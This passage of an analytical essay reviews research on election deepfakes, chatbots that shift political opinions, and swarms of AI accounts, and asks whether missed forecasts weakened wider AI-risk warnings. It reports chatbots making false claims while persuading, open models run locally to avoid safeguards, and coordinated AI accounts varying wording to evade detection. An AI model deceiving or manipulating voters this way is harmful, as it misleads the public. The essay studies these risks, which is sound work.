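| Being believed | Those who believe it mostly agreed already; others distrust the source | Kapoor and Narayanan; Simon and Altay |
| Shifting a choice | Party loyalty is strong and persuasion is hard | Williams; Simon and Altay |
| Shifting enough choices | Most margins are too large | Nobody in particular; it is arithmetic |

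What limited the effect of deepfakes in 2023–2024 matters for later elections, because better software can make up for a faker's lack of skill but can't give voters more time to watch videos.

### The price of a fake without AI

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what each of the 39 deceptive cases in WIRED's database would have cost to make without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. In one case, WIRED had mistaken a video with a hired actor for an AI-generated one.

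These are the researchers' own estimates, but they are plausible. Kramer's side paid $150 for the fake Biden recording even though AI produced the voice, so an impressionist might not have cost much more. Donald Trump shared AI images of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, which implied that Taylor Swift's fans supported him. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that his campaign could have handed out the T-shirts at a rally. Two of the images he shared were real pictures of a supporter.

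So the fakers of 2024 mostly didn't need AI. That doesn't explain why there were so few deepfakes, since at least some people would probably use a cheap method more once it became nearly free. The estimate also covers only one fake at a time, so the comparison works well for a single recording like Kramer's but badly for an automated campaign. A Senate campaign could easily afford $300, but 10,000 versions in different voices and languages would cost $3 million at that price, and software could produce them for far less.

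Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the small effect to demand. People look for stories that fit what they already think, so a false story about Kamala Harris does best among people who already dislike her. Those people already have plenty of such stories, so another thousand would compete for the same readers and win over hardly anyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan think this applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties are equally able to reach voters. It is less reassuring for contests where voters know little about the candidates and hear mainly from one side.

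### Competition for attention, and the difficulty of persuasion

Dan Williams published his argument in early 2024, before most of the year's elections, so he couldn't have fitted it to the results. His essay drew on existing research and concerned Western democracies. He made four points:

1. Online disinformation is not the root of modern political problems, because most people see little of it and those who see a lot mostly agree with it already.
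2. Political persuasion is extremely hard, and its effects often fade quickly.
3. Anyone who wants an audience has to compete for attention and trust with established outlets, which have every reason to expose a rival's fakes.
4. Governments, large companies and mainstream media will have better AI than the people attacking them.

On competition, he noted that the median YouTube video has 40 views and no likes. AI makes such videos easier to produce, but it doesn't make people watch them. On persuasion, he described asking a woman who was worried about AI and elections whether it might trick her into voting for the Conservatives, a party she hated. She conceded that it would not. Psychologists have long found that people think others are more easily influenced than themselves, which may account for some of the alarm.

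His last point is the weakest. A government's better AI doesn't necessarily reach the people who see its opponents' propaganda, or persuade them if it does. The contrast between establishment and outsiders also doesn't hold when the major parties are the propagandists, as in the 2026 American midterms.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the existing research for the Knight First Amendment Institute in July 2025. They had called the fear overblown in 2023, so they too had a forecast to defend. Their best evidence comes from field experiments, which measure how real campaigning affects real voters. An analysis of 40 of these estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and the researchers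 found only small effects on turnout. Researchers also removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates.

These results are a good reason to doubt that the AI advertisements of 2026 changed many votes, but they are weaker evidence that a fake scandal would have little effect. A voter who has seen 754 advertisements learns almost nothing from the next one, but a recording of the candidate taking a bribe would be news to her if she believed it. An average effect of zero is also consistent with a large effect in a rare case.

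Simon and Altay argue that people judge a video more by its source than by its quality, so shaky phone footage shared by the BBC will convince more people than a perfect video from a stranger. They cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and err more by rejecting true stories than by accepting false ones. But AI can be used to exploit trust in a broadcaster by imitating its reports, as the fake Irish news report about Catherine Connolly showed.

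One obstacle in their review, campaign staff's inexperience with AI, looks temporary. A report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found that campaign staff in 2024 mainly used AI for chores such as drafting emails, and that many didn't know how to do more with it. Advertising in 2026 suggests that American campaigns have since learned how. Forecasters who expected campaigns everywhere to use AI may therefore only have been early, even if they were wrong about its effect.

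### Makers who did not want to be caught

*Generative Propaganda* disputes the idea that cost, distribution or saturated demand was the main constraint. It draws on 64 hours of interviews with people including Indian influencers, political consultants and founders of AI companies, who could explain why they had made some things and not others. Many of them could have made deceptive deepfakes and chose not to.

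Some were afraid of the law. One influencer became more careful about facts after being arrested. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, stopped making synthetic media for a time after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry, and later put a visible watermark on his work. Others feared for their careers. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a popular Instagram page, said his industry was so small that nobody would hire him if he did something shady.

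Making the use of AI obvious reduced these risks without spoiling the message. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had deliberately made a picture of a candidate look like a cartoon. Supporters who understood its story didn't care that it wasn't real.

The study's strongest argument is a comparison with other deepfakes. Sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements spread widely in the same years and were made with much the same software. If poor quality or the difficulty of reaching an audience had held back political deepfakes, it should have held these back too. The difference, on this account, is that people who make nude fakes have little reputation to protect and scammers are already breaking the law.

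Another possible reason for the difference is that sexual deepfakes and scams can succeed without changing thousands of votes. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even if nobody believes it, and a scam can pay if it fools one viewer in 100,000. So the comparison fits Simon and Altay's explanation about as well as it fits fear of being caught.

The interviews also have a selection problem, since people who make deceptive deepfakes for a living are less likely to talk to researchers about it. Fear of prosecution can't restrain a foreign government or an anonymous group abroad. Taiwan faces hostile foreign operations, yet deceptive deepfakes were scarcer than expected there too, so something else must have limited them. In the United States, fear seems to have been a poor deterrent by 2026, when most known AI advertisements carried no disclosure.

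### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Perhaps there were few deepfakes because people took the warnings seriously. AI companies had signed their voluntary accord, and The New Republic reported that many planned to restrict certain requests, label AI-made material on platforms and watermark their models' output. Fact-checkers in Taiwan trained the public to recognise fakes, and Indian news organisations set up units to analyse them. If these measures worked, the low counts are partly the campaigners' achievement, and it would be unfair to cite them as evidence against the campaigners.

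ChatGPT's refusals to make pictures of the American candidates give this some support. *Generative Propaganda* also reports that Indian fact-checkers saw people use ElevenLabs' voice cloning less after the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. Almost everyone could have afforded the fee, but paying it tied each user to an identifiable account, and verified accounts were one of the things ControlAI wanted. Still, this is an observation rather than a count, and some users may have gone to another company. Technologists told the paper's researchers that they avoided safeguards altogether by running open models on their own computers.

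The legal duties that ControlAI wanted for developers can't have reduced the effect of deepfakes in 2024, because no American or European version was in force yet. If prevention worked that year, it was through voluntary measures, older laws and public warnings.

Prevention explains the number of deepfakes better than it explains their small effect. Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, were plentiful, and no AI company could have stopped people from making them. If a misleading video could swing a national election, cheap fakes should have been doing so for years, but nobody seems to have shown that they have.

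Better evidence could separate prevention from overestimation. Researchers could:

- **Compare places.** They could count deepfakes by the same method in similar states with and without a law, before and after it took effect. If the law prevented fakes, they should fall where it applied. If the danger was overestimated, there should be few in either place.
- **Compare tools.** When one company blocks the cloning of politicians' voices, researchers could check whether the total number of voice fakes falls or whether fakers move to its rivals.
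- **Test warnings.** They could warn a random half of a group about deepfakes, show everyone the same fake and the same genuine recording, and see what each half believes. The genuine recording matters because a warning that makes people doubt everything has a cost too.

No study of the 2024 elections seems to have made the first two comparisons. California's AB 2839 might have provided a test if a judge hadn't blocked it so soon. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

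### Private messages, small races and elections nobody can rerun

Researchers can't see most private messages, but a study in India examined some of them. Garimella and Chauchard collected two million WhatsApp messages and, as Simon and Altay report, found AI-made material in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that had gone viral, or about 1%. This makes it less likely that public lists missed large numbers of deepfakes in private chats. But a fake sent to 300 families in one village wouldn't have gone viral, and it might still have mattered a great deal to the village council.

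Small races are hard to study even when researchers know about the fake. Suppose they could show it to a random half of the voters in a close race. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in a candidate's support, they would need roughly 39,000 people in each half, or somewhat fewer if they knew how people had planned to vote. Many local elections have fewer voters than that, so a fake could decide one by a single point without researchers being able to detect it.

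An election happens only once, so nobody can check how Slovakia's 2023 vote would have gone without the fake recording of Michal Šimečka. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces, such as unusual gaps between polls and results. That is a fair argument against an enormous effect, but polls are often wrong by several points for ordinary reasons, so an effect of one point could easily go unnoticed. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence excludes strong effects but not subtle ones.

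### Would better deepfakes deceive more people?

Defenders of the 2024 forecasts can argue that the predictions were only early. The technology has improved a great deal, so fakes that were unconvincing or awkward to make in 2024 may now be convincing and easy to make. This would be a good defence if quality had been the main obstacle.

Experiments suggest that the effect of election deepfakes wasn't small only because the technology was at an early stage. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026), an overview of the research, reports that deepfakes can mislead people but don't necessarily do so better than written falsehoods or genuine images taken out of context. That would make sense if people judge a video mainly by who sent it and whether it fits what they know. Experiments can test only the fakes that exist at the time, so future ones might be more effective. But greater realism will add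 little if a sentence of text already works about as well.

There is more reason to think the forecast about trust was early. AlgoSoc reports experiments and field studies in which people who had seen deepfakes trusted genuine news less. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, participants found all types of media less credible after seeing deepfakes, even when the researchers had told them the material was fake. Such damage could build up over years even if no single fake succeeded.

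The distrust people feel after watching a deepfake could fade by the next morning, and trust in the media had been falling for decades before deepfakes existed. Simon and Altay expect that people who doubt unfamiliar videos will rely more on sources they already trust. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years to distinguish between these possibilities, since a survey taken just after someone has watched a fake isn't enough.

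Anyone who says the forecast was only early should also say what would show it to be wrong, because people worried about deepfakes before the elections of 2018, 2020 and 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan trace similar worries back to a failed American bill of 1912 that would have made it a crime to edit photographs of people without their consent.

### Chatbots that change people's minds

The best new evidence for concern about AI and elections involves chatbots rather than fake videos. In late 2025, two large trials found that chatbots can change people's political views by talking to them.

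A deepfake works by making people believe that something happened when it didn't, whereas a chatbot persuades by giving reasons, and can succeed even if the person knows it is a machine and everything it tells them is true. Trials in which chatbots persuade people are therefore not evidence that deepfakes will, and a law that stopped ElevenLabs from cloning Biden's voice would do nothing about chatbots. The trials are more relevant to what Sam Altman told the Senate he was nervous about, and to Harris and Raskin's forecast of automated persuasion, than to the warnings about deepfakes.

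*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. It appeared as a preprint in July and in the journal *Science* in December. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, participants ended up 9.4 points more favourable to the position than people who had no such conversation.

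A 9.4-point shift doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides, since someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees. But it is a large effect for a nine-minute conversation, and participants who talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original change a month later. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or with claims that sounded like facts. Of all the claims the researchers checked, 81% were mostly accurate. But when they told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, who worked on both trials, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When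 the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

Two findings were less alarming than many people had feared. Giving a model personal information about the participant increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain only about 1.6 points.

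A third finding is that Hackenburg and colleagues could raise the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9 by training software to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. That made the model at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is more worrying for regulators because a propagandist could do the same thing without any large developer's permission.

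The other trial concerned candidates rather than issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants were randomly assigned to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Lin and colleagues report that the conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, and that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The models were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, according to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

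Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. Knowing this could have made people more guarded, or more polite than they would be to a bot that contacted them uninvited.

### From a paid survey to a polling station

A third study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), compared chatbots directly with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants in all. In one of them, a short video by a human advocate raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement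 from an earlier study.

In that earlier study, an older model did no better than human campaign material. This is fairly good evidence that chatbots have become more persuasive, so a forecast about them could be early rather than wrong. The models also carried out the persuasion task in every conversation of the first experiment, so company safeguards did not prevent it.

But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words and participants had to reply, so part of the chatbot's advantage may come from taking up more of their time. Chen and colleagues also measured opinions immediately afterwards.

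The 13.5 points for the human video are a reason to be cautious about survey results, because field experiments put the average effect of advertising on how Americans vote in general elections at about zero. The two figures measure different things, since people change their minds about tuition more easily than about which party to support. Still, a chatbot that is one and a half times as effective as an advertisement in a survey may have the same relative advantage in a real campaign, and its effect there would then be almost zero too.

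*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message written by AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that conversation helps, and their trial deserves more weight on that question because it was far larger. Both studies found that tailoring adds little.

The researchers paid their participants, whereas a campaign has to find people who will discuss immigration with its chatbot for nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this difference between the survey and ordinary life perhaps the most important limit on their results. The people most willing to have such a conversation may be those who already care about politics and have made up their minds.

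Whoever controls a popular chatbot wouldn't need to find an audience, because people already ask it questions. Chen and colleagues worry that malicious actors could take over such systems and use them for mass persuasion. Simon and Altay answer that AI companies have not offered political parties this sort of access, and that all but the subtlest attempts would probably cause a scandal. They admit that a company might attempt it for its own political reasons. They also cite a survey in which only 7% of people used AI for news in 2025, though that figure was rising.

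No field trial seems to have measured the effect of chatbots on actual votes, including in the 2026 midterms. A campaign could run one by offering its chatbot to voters in a random selection of precincts and comparing the official results with those in the other precincts. The results would include voters who ignored the chatbot as well as those who talked to it, so the trial would measure the overall effect of offering the chatbot, which is what a campaign needs to know.

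### Swarms of AI accounts

A newer warning combines persuasion with deception. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) predicts that a single operator will soon be able to run thousands of AI-controlled accounts, each with its own personality. The accounts would coordinate, join online communities and stay for months, testing which messages work and varying their wording enough to avoid detection. The paper's 21 authors include Gary Marcus, who had made the firmest prediction at the Senate hearing in 2023, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence.

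A swarm could mislead people without faking a candidate's voice, mainly by using a thousand accounts to make a rare opinion look common. This could work because people tend to move towards what they think others believe. Schroeder and colleagues fear that swarms could also harass people out of public life, or fill the internet with material that later AI models learn from. Among other measures, they want developers to test how persuasive their models are and publish the results before release. This obligation would be quite different from a requirement to block deepfakes.

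Parts of the scheme already exist. An Indian influencer explained in *Generative Propaganda* that people used ChatGPT to vary the captions in coordinated posts because fact-checkers noticed identical ones. The same study cites an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake varied posts than copied ones for a real consensus. The automated accounts that posed as American conservatives in 2024 were a crude version of a swarm. But Schroeder and colleagues offer a policy argument rather than experimental evidence, and nobody has shown that a swarm can change an election.

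Schroeder and colleagues admit that field experiments on online manipulation have found modest changes in attitudes at most. Their example is the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, where 1% of users saw 70% of the posts and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute the small effects to human labour, blunt messages and slow adaptation, all of which AI could improve.

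Kapoor and Narayanan's account of demand suggests instead that the 1% of users who saw most of the Russian posts in 2016 were the people who wanted such material. In that case, an AI swarm would mostly give them more of it. The next large operation that researchers can examine should help to decide between the two explanations. If its posts reach many ordinary users, the failure of 2016 was a poor guide to what AI can do, but if a tiny minority again sees most of them, the Russians were not held back by a lack of cheap labour.

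## Whether the missed forecasts weakened the wider warnings about AI

Someone who remembers the alarm of 2023, and then saw no deepfake swing a national election in 2024, might start to doubt the other things AI safety advocates say, including that AI could kill everyone. For doubt to spread in this way, four things have to be true:

1. The people who made the failed forecast also warn of catastrophe.
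2. The audience knows that they do.
3. The audience thinks the forecast failed.
4. The audience takes the failure as evidence of how well these people judge catastrophic risk.

In a looser version, the audience doesn't keep track of individuals and trusts "AI experts" or "AI alarmists" less as a group. The first two conditions then hardly matter. But distrusting the whole group is less fair, since many people in it may never have forecast anything about elections.

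### How far belief should fall

Suppose a voter thinks a campaigner has a 60% chance of being a sound judge of AI's dangers and a 40% chance of being a poor one. He thinks a sound judge has a 20% chance of raising a false alarm about an election, and a poor judge a 60% chance. The campaigner then raises a false alarm.

Among 100 campaigners like her, 60 would be sound judges, and 12 of them would have raised a false alarm. The other 40 would be poor judges, and 24 of them would have raised one. Only 12 of the 36 false alarms come from sound judges, so the voter's trust in her judgement should fall from 60% to 33%.

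The campaigner also warns that AI may cause a catastrophe. The voter gives this claim a 30% chance of being true if the campaigner is a sound judge and a 5% chance if not. Before the election, he was 60% confident in the campaigner's judgment, so he gave the claim a 60% × 30% + 40% × 5% = 20% chance. Afterwards, he is only 33% confident, so the chance falls to 33% × 30% + 67% × 5%, or about 13%. His estimate has dropped by a third, although he has learned nothing new about AI systems.

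That result depends on treating good judgement as a single quality. Predicting how voters will react to a fake recording takes knowledge of campaigns and persuasion, while judging whether people can control a system more capable than themselves takes knowledge of machine learning. If skill in one field does not predict skill in the other, the voter needs a separate estimate of the campaigner's judgement in each. The false alarm then reduces his trust in her judgement of elections to 33%, but his trust in her judgement of catastrophic risk stays at 60% and his belief in catastrophe stays at 20%.

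Skill at judging elections and skill at judging catastrophic risk probably overlap a little, since anyone who is careless with evidence will do badly at both. Suppose 70% of people who judge elections well also judge catastrophic risk well, compared with 45% of people who judge elections badly. The voter again starts out 60% confident that the campaigner judges catastrophic risk well. After the false alarm, that confidence falls to 53%, and his estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to about 18%. How much the missed election forecasts should matter depends mostly on the size of this overlap, which nobody seems to have measured.

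People's honesty tends to be more consistent across subjects than their skill. Misjudging voters doesn't make a campaigner wrong about other risks, but one who knowingly exaggerated the danger of deepfakes to get a law passed might also exaggerate the risk of extinction. The charge that ControlAI acted in bad faith is therefore potentially more damaging than any failed forecast, though it remains a guess about motives.

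### Warnings that come with a probability

A false alarm is much weaker evidence against someone who warned of a small chance of danger than against someone who said the danger was likely. The short essay *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* argues that when an unlikely disaster doesn't happen, people should ask how likely it is next time instead of dismissing whoever warned them.

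The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose that dangers a sound judge puts at 5% come true 5% of the time, and that dangers a poor judge warns of never do. If the voter is 60% confident that someone is a sound judge, that confidence should fall only to 59% after one such warning comes to nothing. If the same person gives twenty separate warnings and none come true, it should fall to 35%.

This defence only partly works for the campaigners of 2024, because they never said how likely serious harm was. Warnings of extinction more often include a probability. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%.

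People tend to blame whoever warned of a danger that did not occur. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but enormous risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of a severe but unlikely danger from AI than for warning of a likely but smaller one. Their worry is realistic, since even judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified when the risk had not come true. Participants lost less trust in someone whose warning had stated how likely the risk was.

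### Did the audience have reason to connect the claims?

AI safety advocates made at most one of the five firm forecasts about elections, so they overlapped little with the forecasters. But many people gave vaguer warnings about both elections and the wider risks of AI, and a listener might not care whether a warning was vague or firm.

Michael Osborne of Oxford University made both claims and later corrected the one about deepfakes. According to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy*, Osborne, who warns of existential risk from AI, complained in late 2023 about "AI minimizers" who denied the risk of deepfakes. He later admitted he had changed his mind and compared AI's contribution to misinformation to a snowball's contribution to the ocean. A listener who knew this might reasonably trust Osborne more on other subjects, because it showed that he revises his views when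 the evidence changes.

Many people who first encountered the advocates through their campaigns against deepfakes would not have known what else they believed. ControlAI's 2024 statement for legislators did not mention extinction, and the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes included unions and women's groups with no position on it. Supporters who never heard the extinction claim from these groups had no reason to doubt it when the deepfake forecasts proved wrong. Leaving out extinction, which critics called misleading, may therefore have kept the missed forecasts from weakening the wider warning.

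The public may not think the forecast failed. Most voters have never seen the reports and essays in which researchers found that deepfakes had not changed national results in 2024. *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (The American Prospect, April 2026) described a video from the National Republican Senatorial Committee in which a fake James Talarico read out the real Talarico's years-old social media posts, with the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner. A Texan who saw that video could easily have concluded that the warnings were right but two years early.

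People can also count a warning as correct when the disaster doesn't happen. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* describes a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. Most of them considered a flood warning correct if the river had reached a hazardous level. By that standard, a voter might consider the warnings about deepfakes correct if a few alarming ones appeared, even if none changed an election result.

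### False alarms about tornadoes

The most relevant research on false alarms concerns tornado warnings in the United States. About three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in force. People still take shelter, which suggests that a few false alarms do not destroy a forecaster's credibility.

| Research | Design | Result |
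|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, compared across areas | More deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common |
| Trainor and colleagues | Survey of people in counties that had recently had a warning | Less protective action where false alarms were more common |
| Lim and colleagues | Four surveys in the south-eastern United States | No link between a county's actual false alarm rate and protective action |
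| LeClerc and Joslyn | Experiment on salting icy roads | Very high false alarm rates led to worse decisions; a slight reduction made no significant difference |

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found the most serious effect. Expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the share of false alarms was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much areas typically differ. They allowed for other differences between the tornadoes, but they counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored the warnings.

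In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of each event about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Yet almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true rate in most areas was above 50%. Their ratings also didn't predict what they did, so if false alarms changed behaviour, it wasn't because people knew how common they were.

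Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people and found no cry-wolf effect. If anything, participants who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. None of these three teams could assign false alarms to counties at random, so their results may conflict because of other differences between places.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that varied the rate of false alarms. Over many rounds, participants received advice on whether to salt a town's roads and then decided whether to do it. Both very high and very low false alarm rates led to worse decisions than moderate ones. Giving participants the probability of freezing, however, made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar experiment, in which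 flat recommendations to act were less effective than probabilities because they conveyed false certainty, which made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect.

Two summaries of the wider literature differ on how false alarms affect later warnings. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond, provided they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings of hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time, and that openness from the agencies can reduce scepticism. Both stress explaining the reasons for a warning. The campaigners' short statements for politicians left little room for that.

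This is better evidence about future deepfake warnings than about extinction warnings, because tornado warnings come repeatedly from the same agency about the same danger. A closer comparison would be whether false tornado alarms make people doubt the National Weather Service about hurricanes. The nearest result, cited by Lim and colleagues, is from Ripberger and others, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the Service itself. Doubt about deepfakes would spread to warnings about extinction only if people lost trust in whoever gave the warnings. But the finding also implies that an agency can lose trust by failing to warn people before a disaster.

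### What warnings about fakes do to the people who hear them

A warning can have side effects whether or not it comes true. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to three groups. One read an alarming article about disinformation, another read a balanced article that cited the same studies but added evidence of disinformation's limited reach, and the third read nothing.

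On a seven-point scale, the alarming article raised the perceived threat of disinformation by 0.17 points and the balanced article lowered it by 0.81. The alarming article probably had the smaller effect because people were already worried, since participants who read nothing rated the threat at 5.6 on average. The alarming article also raised support for restricting online speech by 0.19 points and lowered satisfaction with American democracy by the same amount, though both results were barely statistically significant. It had no detectable effect on whether people thought election results should be accepted.

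A campaigner who wants regulation may see greater support for restrictions as success. But the fear of disinformation was also easy to reduce in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, and many articles about the quiet elections of 2024 resembled the balanced article used there. People who read those articles may well have become less afraid. The experiment, run in May 2022, did not measure whether such readers also lose faith in the people who had alarmed them, or in warnings about advanced AI.

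Warnings about deepfakes can also make people reject genuine recordings. For *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and they made a deepfake of the same speech. Each of 1,396 participants saw one version, half of them beneath a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

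Among those who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the share who thought it was fake from 24% to 35%. But it also made people more suspicious of the real video, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. In another experiment, the researchers showed 1,925 people a genuine 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. The warning again led people to suspect a fake, and it affected which policies they associated with Romney.

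The participants saw the warning directly above the video, so it probably affected them more than a news story read the week before would have. Other researchers have had better results from informing people. One wrote in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. The wording of a warning matters too. In an experiment described in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, a banner about the reputation of sources made people trust accurate search results less, while Google's banner saying that results were changing quickly had no effect.

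These experiments show that the election alarm had a harmful effect even if nobody remembers who raised it, but they don't show that a failed alarm makes people less afraid of AI catastrophe.

### Do people treat the two dangers as one?

Critics of the extinction warnings have often complained that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

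The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. One experiment suggested that they slightly lowered people's ratings of the impact of these harms, but the effect didn't recur in the next. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on AI risks, accepts this as evidence that the headlines don't distract individuals from immediate harms, but points out that funding and regulators' attention could still shift.

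Hoes and Gilardi found that participants' answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups. People who worried a lot about one did not necessarily worry as much about the other. That makes it more plausible that someone could stop fearing election deepfakes and still fear loss of control. But the study asked about dangers, not about the people who warn of them, and a voter who sees the two dangers as separate can still distrust someone who warns of both.

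Participants also rated the immediate risks as considerably more likely than the existential ones. If the public finds misinformation more believable than extinction, campaigners have a reason to start with misinformation. But doing so is risky, because an election can prove their warnings wrong.

### Who held the quiet elections against the wider warnings

Few critics have argued in print that the failed election forecasts are a reason to doubt warnings about extinction. Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* comes close. It opens with "Artificial intelligence pessimists, take note", which addresses pessimists of every kind, but the rest of the article only summarises Kapoor and Narayanan's study of election deepfakes.

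Two readers went further than the researchers did. In the comments under Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on their website, one called the panic about AI disinformation part of "AI hype", an attempt to make AI seem far more powerful than it is. Another remembered that some people had used predictions of AI misinformation to justify a pause in AI development. Both readers treated the election alarm and the wider warnings about AI as parts of one campaign, and so came close to saying that the missed forecasts weakened those warnings. Two comments don't show how many other people think so.

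Kapoor and Narayanan didn't make this argument in the essay. In the version for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that they were concerned only with political misinformation, and they listed other dangers of AI that they considered real. They also described a history of similar alarms, from OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 to worries in 2024 about image editing on smartphones. Repeated false alarms from the same speaker would give people much more reason to distrust that speaker. In the worked example, a second false alarm would reduce trust in the campaigner from 33% to 14%, and belief in catastrophe from 13% to about 9%. But OpenAI, news outlets and campaign groups raised these alarms at different times, so a reduction this large would be justified only for someone who treats them all as one speaker.

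In *AI, Misinformation, and Witchcraft*, Barthold criticizes experts as a class rather than people who fear AI. He is embarrassed that the World Economic Forum's experts agreed to give opinions on so many subjects outside their fields, and that their greatest fear was misinformation. Those experts had shown little short-term fear of AI itself, so distrusting them gives a reader no particular reason to think AI safer than before.

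People who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf are often thinking of AI models that were supposed to be dangerous and turned out to be safe, rather than of elections. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, told a panel that the advocates had "a crying wolf problem" and that people were starting to discount their predictions. By 2026 some opponents were complaining, in effect, that people believed the warnings too much. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, a senior executive at OpenAI, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home.

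### Belief and policy after 2024

The World Economic Forum's annual survey shows no sign that belief in catastrophic risk fell after 2024, as it might have if the missed forecasts had done serious damage. The adverse outcomes of AI ranked almost the same in the 2026 report as before the elections.

This is a weak test because the respondents are specialists and leaders rather than the public, and "adverse outcomes" covers much more than catastrophe. A ranking also depends on how worried people are about everything else, so AI could keep its place while fear of it rose or fell. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings from June 2024 would make a better starting point, because members of the public rated capability, likelihood and impact separately. Asking a comparable sample the same questions now would show whether belief had changed since the American election, but not why.

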